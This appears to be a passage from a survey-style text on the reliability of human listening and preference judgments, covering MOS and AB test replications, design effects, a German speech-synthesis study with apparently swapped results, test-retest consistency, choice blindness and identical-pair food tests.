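In *MOS vs. AB* (2023), Camp, Kenter and colleagues reported a replication of Google's own listening tests. They looked for cases where Google had compared two systems on the same material using one AB test and a separate MOS test for each system. They sorted these sets of three tests into four groups, according to whether only the AB test, only the two MOS tests, both or neither had shown a statistically significant difference. They drew ten sets from each group. Some sets shared a MOS test, so the 40 sets contained 113 tests instead of 120.

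Each test had about 1,000 stimuli (single recordings or pairs), with one rating per stimulus. In the MOS tests, listeners rated how natural a recording sounded on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. In the AB tests, they rated which of two recordings sounded better on a seven-point scale from −3 to +3. Zero meant "about the same", and the three points on either side meant "slightly better", "better" and "much better". About 60% of the tests were in English and the rest were in six other languages.

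Google ran the original tests online between September 2021 and September 2022 and repeated them in October and November 2022. The questions, the stimuli and the maximum number of ratings per listener stayed the same. Some listeners may have taken part in both runs.

| Score | Correlation between runs | Rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| AB score | 0.975 ± 0.02 | 0.81 ± 0.11 |
| MOS of one system | 0.956 ± 0.02 | 0.90 ± 0.05 |
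| Difference between the two MOS in a set | 0.835 ± 0.10 | 0.60 ± 0.21 |
| Difference between one MOS and a randomly chosen other | 0.945 ± 0.04 | 0.89 ± 0.07 |

When the tests were run again, AB scores replicated more closely than differences between MOS tests. A difference between two averages includes the errors of both, and Google's systems were often so similar that these errors were large compared with the true difference. When Camp and colleagues paired each system with a random other system, the differences between systems were larger, so the correlation rose from 0.835 to 0.945 even though the MOS tests were no more precise.

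The correlation of 0.975 for AB tests also depends on which systems Google compared. Half of the AB tests in the sample had originally found a significant difference, and a sample of only near-ties would give a lower correlation even if every test were just as precise. The rank correlation, which a few large differences can't dominate, was only 0.81, and its margin of error overlaps with that for MOS differences. Some of the advantage of AB tests could also come from the question, since AB listeners judged which recording was "better" and MOS listeners judged how "natural" a recording was.

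### Why ordinary error bars were too narrow

A test's standard error measures how far its average score is likely to be from the average that an unlimited number of ratings would give. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the ratings by the square root of their number. If two runs of a test each have a standard error of s, their scores should differ by 2s/√π on average, or about 1.13s.

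By this calculation, AB scores should have changed by 0.029 points between runs but changed by 0.050, and MOS should have changed by 0.024 points but changed by 0.068. Camp and colleagues conclude that the ordinary standard errors were too small by a factor of 1.67 for AB tests and 2.83 for MOS tests. If every test were off by these factors, an interval meant to contain the true score 95% of the time would contain it about three-quarters of the time for AB tests and half the time for MOS tests.

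The usual formula assumes that ratings are independent, but one listener's ratings tend to resemble each other. In a MOS test, a strict listener gives low marks to everything. In an AB test, strictness mostly cancels out because a strict listener marks both recordings down. However, a listener who dislikes the slightly breathy tone of a new voice will tend to prefer the old voice on every sentence. Their twentieth rating then adds much less information than another listener's first.

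The design effect measures how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per listener and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same listener. ρ is an intraclass correlation like those described earlier, but it groups ratings by listener instead of by item. Dividing the total number of ratings by the design effect gives the number of independent ratings that would be equally informative.

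Suppose 50 listeners give 20 ratings each and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the 1,000 ratings carry as much information as about 345 independent ones. The true standard error is √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times the ordinary one, which is close to the shortfall in Google's AB tests. The shortfall in its MOS tests corresponds to a design effect of about 8, which would make 1,000 ratings as informative as about 125 independent ones.

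With ρ still at 0.1, the value of 1,000 ratings depends heavily on how many people gave them:

| Listeners | Ratings each | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.9 | 345 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | 92 |

More ratings from the same people add information only up to a limit. However many ratings those 50 listeners gave, they could never be worth more than 500 independent ones (50/0.1).

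Camp and colleagues tested this explanation with two methods that account for clustering. One used a version of the design effect. The other was a cluster bootstrap, which draws listeners at random with replacement, keeps all of each listener's ratings, recalculates the average, and repeats this 10,000 times to see how much the average varies. The methods predicted changes of 0.068 to 0.069 points for MOS, where the observed change was 0.068, and 0.045 to 0.046 points for AB tests, where it was 0.050. The researchers also reassigned the MOS ratings at random to imaginary listeners with the same numbers of ratings as the real ones. The standard errors fell back to nearly their ordinary size, so the increase had come from real similarities within each listener's ratings.

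The clustered standard errors predicted less well which individual tests would change most. Their rank correlation with the actual changes in MOS was 0.38, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary standard errors. For AB tests, they did no better than the ordinary ones. MOS changed more in tests with fewer listeners, but changes in AB scores were not significantly related to the number of listeners. The researchers suggest that AB tests may be better when listeners are hard to recruit. That is plausible, but 40 AB tests are too few to rule out a moderate effect of listener numbers.

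Both runs used the same recordings, so differences between recordings couldn't have caused any of the changes in scores. The ordinary standard error includes those differences, so if anything it should have overestimated the change. Repeating the tests with new sentences would probably have changed the scores slightly more.

### Older voices and the number of listeners

Earlier replications mostly used MOS tests from the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running competition between speech synthesis systems. Camp and colleagues describe one study in which old and new scores correlated strongly, although the old systems tended to score lower than they had originally. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) found a much larger drop. They had listeners rate the best example of each older technology from the 2013 challenge alongside four modern systems. The old systems scored a full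 point lower than in 2013, on a scale from 1 to 5, but Camp and colleagues note that the order of these systems stayed the same.

Listeners tend to spread their ratings over the whole scale, so the same recording may score 4 among the systems of 2013 and 3 next to a nearly human voice. ADAPT's *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric* summarizes four later experiments, in which both better and worse systems in a test affected the scores of the rest. Google's MOS scores showed no such drift, changing by an average of 0.015 ± 0.021 points, but each test contained only one system and was repeated within about a year.

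A MOS therefore means little outside the test that produced it. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues (2025), in *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech*, advise researchers comparing their system with an older one to include both in a new test instead of quoting the old score. An AB test partly avoids this problem because each judgment compares two specific samples.

Many tests have also had too few listeners to replicate well. *Are we using enough listeners?* (Wester, Valentini-Botinhao and Henter, 2015) surveyed the speech synthesis papers from a major 2014 conference. Of 24 studies with preference tests, 15 had at most 20 listeners and two didn't give a number. Of 22 studies with MOS tests, 13 had at most 20.

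Researchers drew progressively larger groups from the listeners in the 2013 Blizzard Challenge to find out how many listeners a test needs. The challenge had compared eleven voices, including a human one, and each listener had rated most of them five times for naturalness. The ranking from 30 paid listeners in soundproof booths correlated at more than 0.98 with the final ranking. Volunteers listening at home gave noisier ratings. Larger groups of speech experts distinguished more pairs of voices, but the experts' ranking of the voices by similarity to the original speaker matched the overall ranking less closely than other groups' rankings did.

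Wester and colleagues recommend at least 30 listeners and 150 judgments for each mean opinion score, and considerably more for tests run online. Both minimums matter because ratings from the same listener tend to be correlated. If that correlation (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect makes 150 ratings from 30 listeners equivalent to about 107 independent ratings, but 150 from ten listeners equivalent to only about 63.

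These minimums may still be too low for many current tests. The smaller groups' rankings matched the final ranking partly because the final ranking included their ratings, as Wester and colleagues acknowledge. More importantly, the eleven voices varied widely in quality, and telling apart two nearly equal voices takes far more judgments. A later section gives the number.

### A German study with its results reversed

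In the ReproNLP project, research teams repeat published human evaluations of language technology. One of these evaluations was a 2022 preference test of German synthetic speech from two types of synthesizer, FastSpeech 2 and Tacotron 2. The developers had trained a baseline version of each on 29 hours of German speech, and a low-resource version on short samples of eight other languages and then on 30 minutes of German. Thirty-four native speakers compared the two versions of each synthesizer on six sentences and could answer that both were about equally good.

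Hürlimann and Cieliebak (2023), in *Reproducing a Comparative Evaluation of German Text-to-Speech Systems*, repeated the test with the same recordings and 157 new raters. As labeled, the results bore no resemblance to the original:

| Synthesizer | Answer | Original | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech 2 | Baseline better | 31% | 12% |
| | Low-resource better | 25% | 50% |
| | About equal | 43% | 38% |
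| Tacotron 2 | Baseline better | 11% | 29% |
| | Low-resource better | 52% | 29% |
| | About equal | 37% | 41% |

The correlation between the two columns of percentages is 0.002. But the repeat's figures for FastSpeech closely match the original figures for Tacotron, and vice versa. Swapping the two synthesizers' names in one study would raise the correlation to 0.991, and no percentage would then differ by more than four points between the studies.

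All six percentages are unlikely to line up this closely by luck, because there were very few ways to rearrange the results. The match still deserves some suspicion because it was found by rearranging the data after the fact. Hürlimann and Cieliebak checked their own files and found that every video they had shown matched the correct recording. They couldn't check the original videos, which no longer exist. Another team's repeat with 37 responses also failed to match the published figures, so the mistake was probably in the original study. If so, the low-resource method improved FastSpeech and made no clear difference to Tacotron, whereas the published results had favored it for Tacotron.

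One statistical test still showed a difference between the repeat and the original after the swap. For this test, Hürlimann and Cieliebak calculated how often each person preferred the low-resource version and compared the results with the original percentages. But the resulting intervals also excluded the repeat's own overall percentages. Almost everyone answered the same number of questions, so the average per person should equal the overall percentage, and the problem is probably in the calculation.

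Individual raters in the repeat agreed very little, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 overall, 0.18 for FastSpeech and 0.055 for Tacotron. Assuming the names were swapped, the percentages still matched those of the first test almost exactly. Each percentage averages over hundreds of answers, so most of the disagreement between individuals cancels out. It is less certain that the result would hold for other sentences, because both studies used the same six.

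### When voices are nearly equal

Listeners agree less as synthetic voices improve. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, published in September 2026, examined votes on about 2,700 pairs of recordings from four commercial systems, with 15 forced choices per pair. Random halves of the 15 listeners favored the same recording on only 53% of pairs. On an older collection of 187 systems, many with audible flaws, the figure was 81%.

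The preferences in the older collection came from ratings of single recordings, so the two figures also come from different test formats. This probably doesn't explain the drop, since direct comparisons were the more reliable format in Google's replication. Listeners had less basis for choosing when neither recording had an obvious flaw.

The 53% agreement rate implies a very weak preference. If all pairs were equally close, half-panels of seven or eight listeners would agree that often with a true split of about 56 to 44. Two individual listeners would then agree about 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

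Overall, each of the four systems won between 49% and 51% of its votes. If these even totals hid strong preferences that cancelled out, such as a clear preference for one system on questions and another on statements, the two halves of a panel would usually have agreed about each pair, but they did not. Listeners also took about as long to decide on pairs with large majorities as on evenly split ones, as one would expect if many of the large majorities arose by chance.

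A test of two nearly equal systems can therefore give a stable score even when judgments of single pairs are unstable, as in the earlier example of a 62–38 split. If listeners prefer voice A to voice B 55% of the time on every sentence, two listeners who hear the same pair will agree only 50.5% of the time. But a test with 1,000 ratings, equivalent to 345 independent ones as in the example above, has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, so A would win about 97% of such tests.

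If the voices were exactly equal, A's score would be just as stable, staying close to 50% of the votes in test after test, but A would come out ahead in only half of the tests. A repeat of the commercial comparison would probably find four shares near 50% again, quite possibly in a different order. That result would be reliable evidence that the systems are about equally good, but it would be of very little use for training a model to predict which recording people prefer.

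People agree more often about music, where recent comparisons have covered a wider range of quality. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had 31 annotators compare 4,027 pairs of AI-generated recordings from 23 systems, ranging from early open models to current commercial products. The annotators judged which recording was better as music and which followed the instructions better. When annotators judged the 500 test-set pairs again, they matched the original labels 75.2% of the time on musical quality (alpha = 0.504) and 75.0% on instructions (alpha = 0.500).

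Agreement was somewhat lower on 492 other comparisons that had received several votes, with alphas of 0.447 for musical quality and 0.382 for instructions. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because annotators often decided before they had heard a whole recording, so one might miss a clumsy ending that another heard. The median recording lasted 30 seconds, but the median listening time was 13.5 seconds.

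Ma and colleagues also compared their annotators with their reward model, which picked the preferred recording 78% of the time for musical quality and 74% for instructions. They take the closeness of these figures to the 75% agreement between people as a sign that the benchmark is valid. A model's accuracy can legitimately be slightly higher than the agreement rate, because at 75% agreement the reliability ceiling is somewhere between 75% and 85%.

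A high rate of majority answers can be weak evidence of agreement, as another music dataset shows. For *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared recordings from seven systems and could declare a tie. On 126 pairs with three annotators each, a majority gave the same answer 88% of the time for musicality and 76% for sound quality. But three people answering at random, with ties as common as in the full dataset, would reach a majority about 80% of the time. If two votes for a tie don't count as a majority, the figure is 72% for musicality and 63% for sound quality. The annotators may have agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance, especially about sound quality.

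### What the listeners were asked

Nobody can properly repeat a listening test without knowing the question listeners were asked, and many papers omit it. Le Maguer, Lecorvé and colleagues described this as a persistent problem in *Enabling the replicability of speech synthesis perceptual evaluations* (2025). They cite the survey by Wester and colleagues, which found the question, the language and the listening conditions missing from many papers. They also cite a 2023 review, which found that researchers still often omitted the exact question and that its wording strongly affected the ratings.

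If a second team has to guess how the question was worded and gets a different result, it can't tell whether the first result was a fluke or the new listeners answered a different question. A matching result can also seem more informative than it is, since the new listeners may have judged something else. Cooper and colleagues warn that papers often use "naturalness" to describe tests whose question was worded differently. The German study seems to be an example, since Hürlimann and Cieliebak describe it as a test of naturalness but, as far as they could tell, the instructions to raters never mentioned the word.

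The researchers could repeat the test only because its developers sent them the instructions, answer options and recordings. The researchers still couldn't randomize the question order as the developers had reported doing, because the survey software couldn't shuffle the questions without separating them from their videos. The software may have changed since the original study, or the developers may have done something different from what they reported.

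Le Maguer and colleagues propose that researchers publish a complete "recipe" with each test, containing the recordings, the pages listeners saw, the settings and the anonymized answers. They offer free software for this. If the German developers had published a recipe in 2022, anyone could have checked within minutes whether the names were swapped.

Cooper and colleagues ask for less in their guidelines for reviewers, which require papers to report the question, the rating scale, the statistical test, and the numbers of listeners, recordings per system and ratings per recording. Readers can use those numbers to calculate how many ratings the average listener gave, but they need the individual answers to calculate the design effect, because it also depends on how similar each listener's ratings were. For pairwise comparisons, the guidelines suggest standard tests such as the t-test and the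 binomial test. In their usual form, these tests treat every judgment as independent, so a paper could meet all the requirements and still report error bars as narrow as the ones that failed in Google's replication.

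## Asking the same person twice, and switching the answer

Repeated listening tests mostly compare one group's average with another's, so they reveal little about whether an individual would make the same choice again. Most of the evidence on that question comes from experiments with gambles.

### Repeated choices between gambles

In a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, participants could accept or refuse a bet that won them a prize about a third of the time and cost them five cents otherwise. One participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. For prizes in between, this person sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet, accepting more often as the prize grew. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) describes this experiment and summarizes eight later ones in which people chose between the same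 two gambles on two occasions. On average, participants changed between 12% and 33% of their choices, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce.

In one of the eight experiments, Hey and Orme (1994, *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*) asked 80 people the same 100 questions twice, 7 to 10 days apart, and participants changed about 25% of their choices. Some participants never changed a choice, while others changed half, the rate expected from guessing. In another experiment the overall rate was only 12%, but it ranged from 0% to 40% depending on the question. So inconsistency depends on both the person and the question. The size of the financial incentive seems to matter less. In an experiment with a single repeated question, 26% of people changed their choice, compared with 27% when the incentive was smaller.

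A person who changes 25% of their choices when asked again may still have fairly clear preferences. If someone picks their usual favorite with probability q each time, independently, they switch with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 25% when q is about 85%.

Inconsistency of this size could account for much of the disagreement between people. Stott gave participants 90 choices between gambles and reports the share who picked each gamble. Based on those shares, two randomly chosen participants would have disagreed about 33% of the time. Across the eight experiments with repeated questions, people disagreed with their own earlier choices about 23% of the time on average. Those experiments used different gambles from Stott's, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that lasting differences in taste add only about ten points of disagreement.

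People may answer inconsistently because each choice depends on the questions just before it. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested this by having people choose between the same pairs of gambles four times in one session, twice in each of two orders. In their first experiment, the 155 participants who passed an attention check made the same choice in 80.7% of comparisons between rounds. Repeating the order made no difference. Participants were more consistent when the average payouts of the two gambles were further apart.

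Participants also became more consistent as the session went on, but they didn't get better at choosing the gamble with the higher average payout. Instead, they increasingly followed simple rules. Someone who compares chatbot answers all day could become more consistent in the same way, for instance by routinely picking the longer answer. A rise in test-retest agreement therefore isn't good evidence that the judgments have improved.

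### Guessing, wavering and changing one's mind

A person whose answer changes may have guessed, may have a real but inconsistent leaning, or may have changed their mind. Political scientists have argued over these explanations since *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers the same Americans gave to policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, people's earlier answers poorly predicted their later ones.

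Converse found that the data could fit an extreme model in which some people never change their views and everyone else guesses each time. With two possible answers, half of the guessers will give the same answer twice by chance, so there are twice as many guessers as people who change sides. For example, if 25% of people changed sides, 50% were guessing.

The third survey, in 1960, tested whether people who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 had changed their minds. If they had, most should have kept their new answer. If they were guessing, only half should have. But only half of the people with a real but inconsistent leaning would also be expected to keep their second answer, because someone who has answered once each way, without any lasting change of view, is equally likely to match either answer the third time, however strong their leaning is. A third round can therefore reveal changes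 of mind but can't separate guessers from people who waver.

Even a fourth round wouldn't help much in telling whether half the people are guessing or everybody is wavering equally. If 25% of answers change between any two rounds, 56% of people will give the same answer four times if half are guessing, and 53% will if everybody is wavering equally.

Other researchers have drawn different conclusions from the same surveys. *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* uses a model in which a person's answers can vary around a real attitude, and rejects the view that only 20% to 30% of Americans had true attitudes on policy. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, by Freeder, Lenz and Turney, reports that researchers still disagree about whether the instability is real or comes from measurement error. Genuine changes of mind probably account for only a small part of the instability.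 In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey examined 183 questions from American surveys between 2006 and 2014 and found that the answers fit a model of settled dispositions better than one in which people actively update their views.

### Repeated judgments of AI outputs

Few researchers have asked people to compare the same AI outputs twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) includes one such retest. In the study, 87 people compared answers to questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. In each pair, the same chatbot had written one answer with access to facts about the person and one without. Participants could call either answer much better or slightly better, or call the two about the same. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

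The ten people preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of comparisons (51 of 75). The rate was 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six, though it makes sense that people repeat strong preferences more often. The true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%, and that range would be wider if some people were much more consistent than others.

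Chance agreement here is below 50%, so the 58.6% is further above chance than it may appear. All 75 comparisons had produced a preference the first time, so anyone who answered "about the same" the second time no longer preferred the same answer. Participants in the full study gave that answer 18% of the time. Someone who called ties that often and otherwise chose at random would have preferred the same answer about 41% of the time. Slight preferences therefore seem to contain some information, although the researchers considered them too inconsistent to use for their reward model.

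Qiu, Hu and colleagues found much steadier judgments in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, published in November 2026. They asked eight annotators to rate how similar two chatbot answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The annotators rated overall similarity first and then, a day later, similarity of meaning and of form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the order reversed and at least 12 other items in between. For each of the three questions, none of the 24 repeated ratings differed from the first by more than one point.

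This seems far more stable than the 68% in the October study, partly because the two studies counted differently. Qiu and colleagues' annotators gave exactly the same rating 67% of the time for overall similarity, 75% for form and 79% for meaning. The rate for overall similarity is about the same as the October study's 68%, and the other two are higher.

Still, the similarity ratings were steadier on a comparable measure. On the five-step preference scale, a person who has called answer A much better must move at least two steps to stop preferring it. People dropped their preference in 12 of the 46 comparisons where it was strong at first (16% of all 75 comparisons). No similarity rating moved two steps. But the samples are small. Even if 10% of similarity ratings on one of the questions tended to move two steps or more, 24 repeats would include no such moves about 8% of the time.

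The tasks also differed in ways that should make the similarity ratings more consistent. An annotator who sees a pair again within the same session may remember the first rating, which is harder after three days. Two answers are equally similar in either order, whereas order can affect which one people prefer. Similarity may be easier to judge because the annotator doesn't have to decide how much accuracy, length and tone matter.

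Annotators who rated the same pair twice always came within one point of their earlier rating, while two different annotators rating the same pair were within one point of each other 78% to 84% of the time, depending on the question. Some of the disagreement between annotators therefore probably came from lasting differences in how they judged similarity, although remembering their earlier ratings would also have made them look more consistent with themselves.

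Neither study gives a good estimate of test-retest agreement for the paid raters who produce most preference data. Those raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. The participants in the October study judged answers to their own questions, and knowing what they had wanted may have made them more consistent.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Test-retest agreement can be high even when a different way of asking would produce the opposite preference. The best-known example comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who described it in 1971. Consider two bets that several experiments have used:

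- a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1
- an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50

Both bets are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the first bet when they compare the two, but put a higher price on the second when they value each separately. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

*Preference Reversals* (Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues, 2015) replicated the effect and found that people took longer to make choices that contradicted their own prices. It attributes the pattern to noisy valuations combined with a tendency to overprice long shots. Averaging many answers would reduce the noise but not the overpricing.

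Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference while answering a question, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time, rather than reporting one they already had. For example, a question about price may draw attention to the $16 prize, while a direct choice may draw attention to the near certainty of winning $4.

The same could happen with chatbot answers. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each answer separately. If direct comparison draws attention to different qualities, they might have picked different winners that way. They could be perfectly consistent within each format, so repeating either one alone would not reveal the disagreement between them.

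### Four types of response

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should find out whether annotators' answers are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They divide answers into four types and propose ways to recognize each.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Proposed check | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question in another session | Exclude it or give it less weight |
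| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask an equivalent question in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A flaw in the task or in how the person carried it out | Vary the order of the options, and test whether groups of people interpret the criteria differently | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
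| Genuine preference | The person's own values or tastes, perhaps only partly formed | See whether the answer passes the other checks, fits related views and predicts behavior | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency checks can't catch every problem. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and both could answer consistently while judging different qualities. To detect this, researchers would have to interview annotators or compare patterns of answers across groups.

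To try out the repeat check, the researchers searched the PRISM chatbot conversations for people who had rated the same answer to the same message more than once. They found 44 cases in which the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

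These counts don't show how common each type is in preference data, because the researchers looked only at ratings that had changed a lot, which excluded stable preferences. In a broader set of 683 pairs of identical or very similar items, the same person's ratings were less than 15 points apart 80% of the time. The researchers also separated non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by subject matter. They classed an inconsistent rating of a greeting as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. They classed an inconsistent rating of the answer about Kanye as a constructed preference because people could reasonably judge it in different ways. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definitions.

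The ratings of the greeting may have varied simply because PRISM participants often saw answers from several chatbots side by side. A plain greeting might deserve a higher mark next to a broken reply than next to a warmer greeting.

Repeating a question once is also a poor way to tell whether an individual answer is a guess or a real preference. If half the answers in a dataset were guesses and the other half came from people who choose their favorite 80% of the time, 50% of the guesses and 68% of the real preferences would stay the same on a second occasion. Discarding every answer that changed would remove about a third of the real preferences, and guesses would still make up 42% of the remaining data.

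The check works better for groups of answers than for single ones. A few hundred repeated comparisons could show that people are consistent about coding questions and close to guessing about poems, without showing which answers about poems were guesses. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly answer the objection that checks cost too much by proposing to repeat a small subset of items instead of the whole dataset.

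Another objection is that inconsistent annotators aren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the wording and subject of the prompt. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one annotator gave the maximum of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. This is strong evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't rule out inattention. Attention checks catch people who barely read anything, but someone who passes them may still skim a technical paragraph and miss that it describes sabotage.

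### Switching the chosen answer

In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain why they had chosen the face they had actually rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants detected only 13% of these switches at the time and gave confident, detailed reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson and his colleagues call this choice blindness. Detection was more common in a later experiment about moral attitudes, at 33% to 50%.

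Wu repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of short answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. After half of the choices, Wu showed participants one answer on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them for an explanation. On four of those ten pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected. Participants reported 18 of the 200 switches (9%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

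One participant picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" for Lucifer to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The software recorded each participant's choice before switching the answer, and the switch did not alter that record. In ordinary data collection, nobody replaces the chosen answer. The 91% is therefore not an error rate for preference labels and cannot be used to calculate one. Wu nevertheless takes the result as evidence that the labels used to train chatbots are unstable, and argues that people who notice a switch without objecting still produce a corrupted training signal.

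A participant could miss the switch and still have had a good reason for the first choice. The explanation page showed only the rejected answer, so to notice the switch, participants had to reread the text and remember that they had rejected it. Many may have typed the reason they already had in mind without looking closely at the page.

The explanations offer some support for this. Of the 200, 69 fit the answer the person had chosen, 42 fit the replacement, 71 were too vague to match to either, and the other 18 reported the switch. The 69 are mild evidence for the recorded labels, since these people seem to have remembered what they liked about their choice. But the lead of 69 over 42 is not very secure, because AI models did most of the sorting and a second round of checks covered only the explanations that seemed to fit the replacement. That round moved 13 of them to other groups. Before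 it, the group that fit the original choice and the group that fit the replacement may have been about the same size.

Some participants also noticed more than they reported. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of them, including nine who didn't report the switch when it happened but described it in a questionnaire at the end. They may have assumed the website had made a mistake, or not wanted to delay a paid task. Criticizing the displayed answer counted as detection only if the person also wrote that they hadn't chosen it.

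The experiment is better evidence about explanations. If people can defend an answer they rejected moments earlier, their written reasons are not a reliable guide to why they chose as they did. So asking annotators to justify their choices is a weak quality check, at least when they see only one answer while writing. If faulty software mixed up the two answers, many annotators would probably write a plausible justification for the wrong one.

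Missing a switch might still indicate a weak preference, since people who strongly disliked an answer should be surprised to see it presented as their choice. The experiment can't test this because participants didn't record how strong their preferences were. Wu's evidence that weak preferences are easier to switch comes from a separate experiment that gave AI judges false statements about what they had chosen.

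Wu's participants' choices matched the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more worrying for label quality than the 91%. It is also lower than the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. But the 56.1% figure compares different people's choices, and Wu's participants, like Anthropic's researchers, were judging answers in other people's conversations.

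A direct test would be to bring the participants back a few days later, show them both answers again and ask them to choose. The pairs without a switch would provide an ordinary test-retest rate. A lower rate on the switched pairs would mean that the switch had altered people's preferences. Earlier experiments suggest that it would. In one, which Wu cites, switching faces affected participants' later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

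The retest would also show whether choice blindness is related to unreliable labels. If it is, the people who missed the most switches should also be the least consistent on the pairs where their answer wasn't switched.

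## Preferences between identical samples

A person who gives the same answer twice may still be responding to something other than the two items. Food researchers test for this by serving people two samples of the same product, without saying so, and asking which one they prefer. They call this an identical pair or a placebo pair. Most people state a preference, even though "no preference" seems the only sensible answer.

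### Cigarettes, chips and juice

In an experiment published in 1980, Ennis and Collins mailed consumers two cigarettes, one from the start and one from the end of the same production run. Of the consumers, 40% preferred the first, 40% preferred the second and 20% had no preference. The split was similar for each of four brands, with 1,787 people in all. The questionnaire may have encouraged preferences, because it first asked people to compare the cigarettes on flavor, draw, aftertaste and other attributes. Someone who had just said that one cigarette had a better flavor would probably then say they preferred it.

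In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave pairs of identical samples to more than 2,000 people, using potato chips in the main experiments. About 30% of Americans answered "no preference", whether that option came first, second or third on the answer sheet. Koreans chose it less often. In *Biases in paired preference tests*, Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019) found a similar gap between 96 Americans and 192 Japanese participants, who each compared six pairs of grapefruit juices. In three of the pairs, the two juices were identical, and for these Americans answered "no preference" 24% of the time and Japanese participants 9%.

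Changing the answer format makes some difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, served potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies, and a majority of people stated preferences between identical samples. Slightly fewer did so when they rated each sample on a scale, with equal ratings counted as no preference. A six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy produced the fewest false preferences of the formats tested, which included a nine-point liking scale.

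Kim and colleagues attribute this to the scale having fewer points, not to its wording. That is plausible, since someone who rated both samples at random would give equal ratings one time in six on the shorter scale and one time in nine on the longer one. But a shorter scale also hides small but real preferences.

Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, found that fewer people stated a preference between identical samples of chips, milk or orange juice when some of the answer options concerned buying instead of liking. They describe the change in wording as only a step toward a solution.

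### Why people state a preference

People asked which of two drinks is better may assume that the drinks differ. Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, used unusual instructions and questions to reverse that expectation. When researchers keep only the participants who state no preference between identical samples, they usually keep about 20–35% of the group. With the reversed expectation, they could keep 80–90%.

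This is the best evidence that expectations produce many of the false preferences. But it doesn't show that the new instructions made people pay more attention to taste. People who expect the samples to match may also answer "no preference" because of that expectation rather than the taste. To check this, researchers could test whether people given the same instructions still state preferences between products that clearly differ.

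Jeon and colleagues also raised the rate of "no preference" answers, to as much as 60%, by offering two or three versions of that answer instead of one. The extra options may have made that answer seem more acceptable. However, ticking boxes at random would produce a similar pattern: 33% with one such option out of three, 50% with two out of four and 60% with three out of five. Random ticking can't explain the rates of 24% and 9% for grapefruit juice, which are low enough to suggest that people were avoiding the answer.

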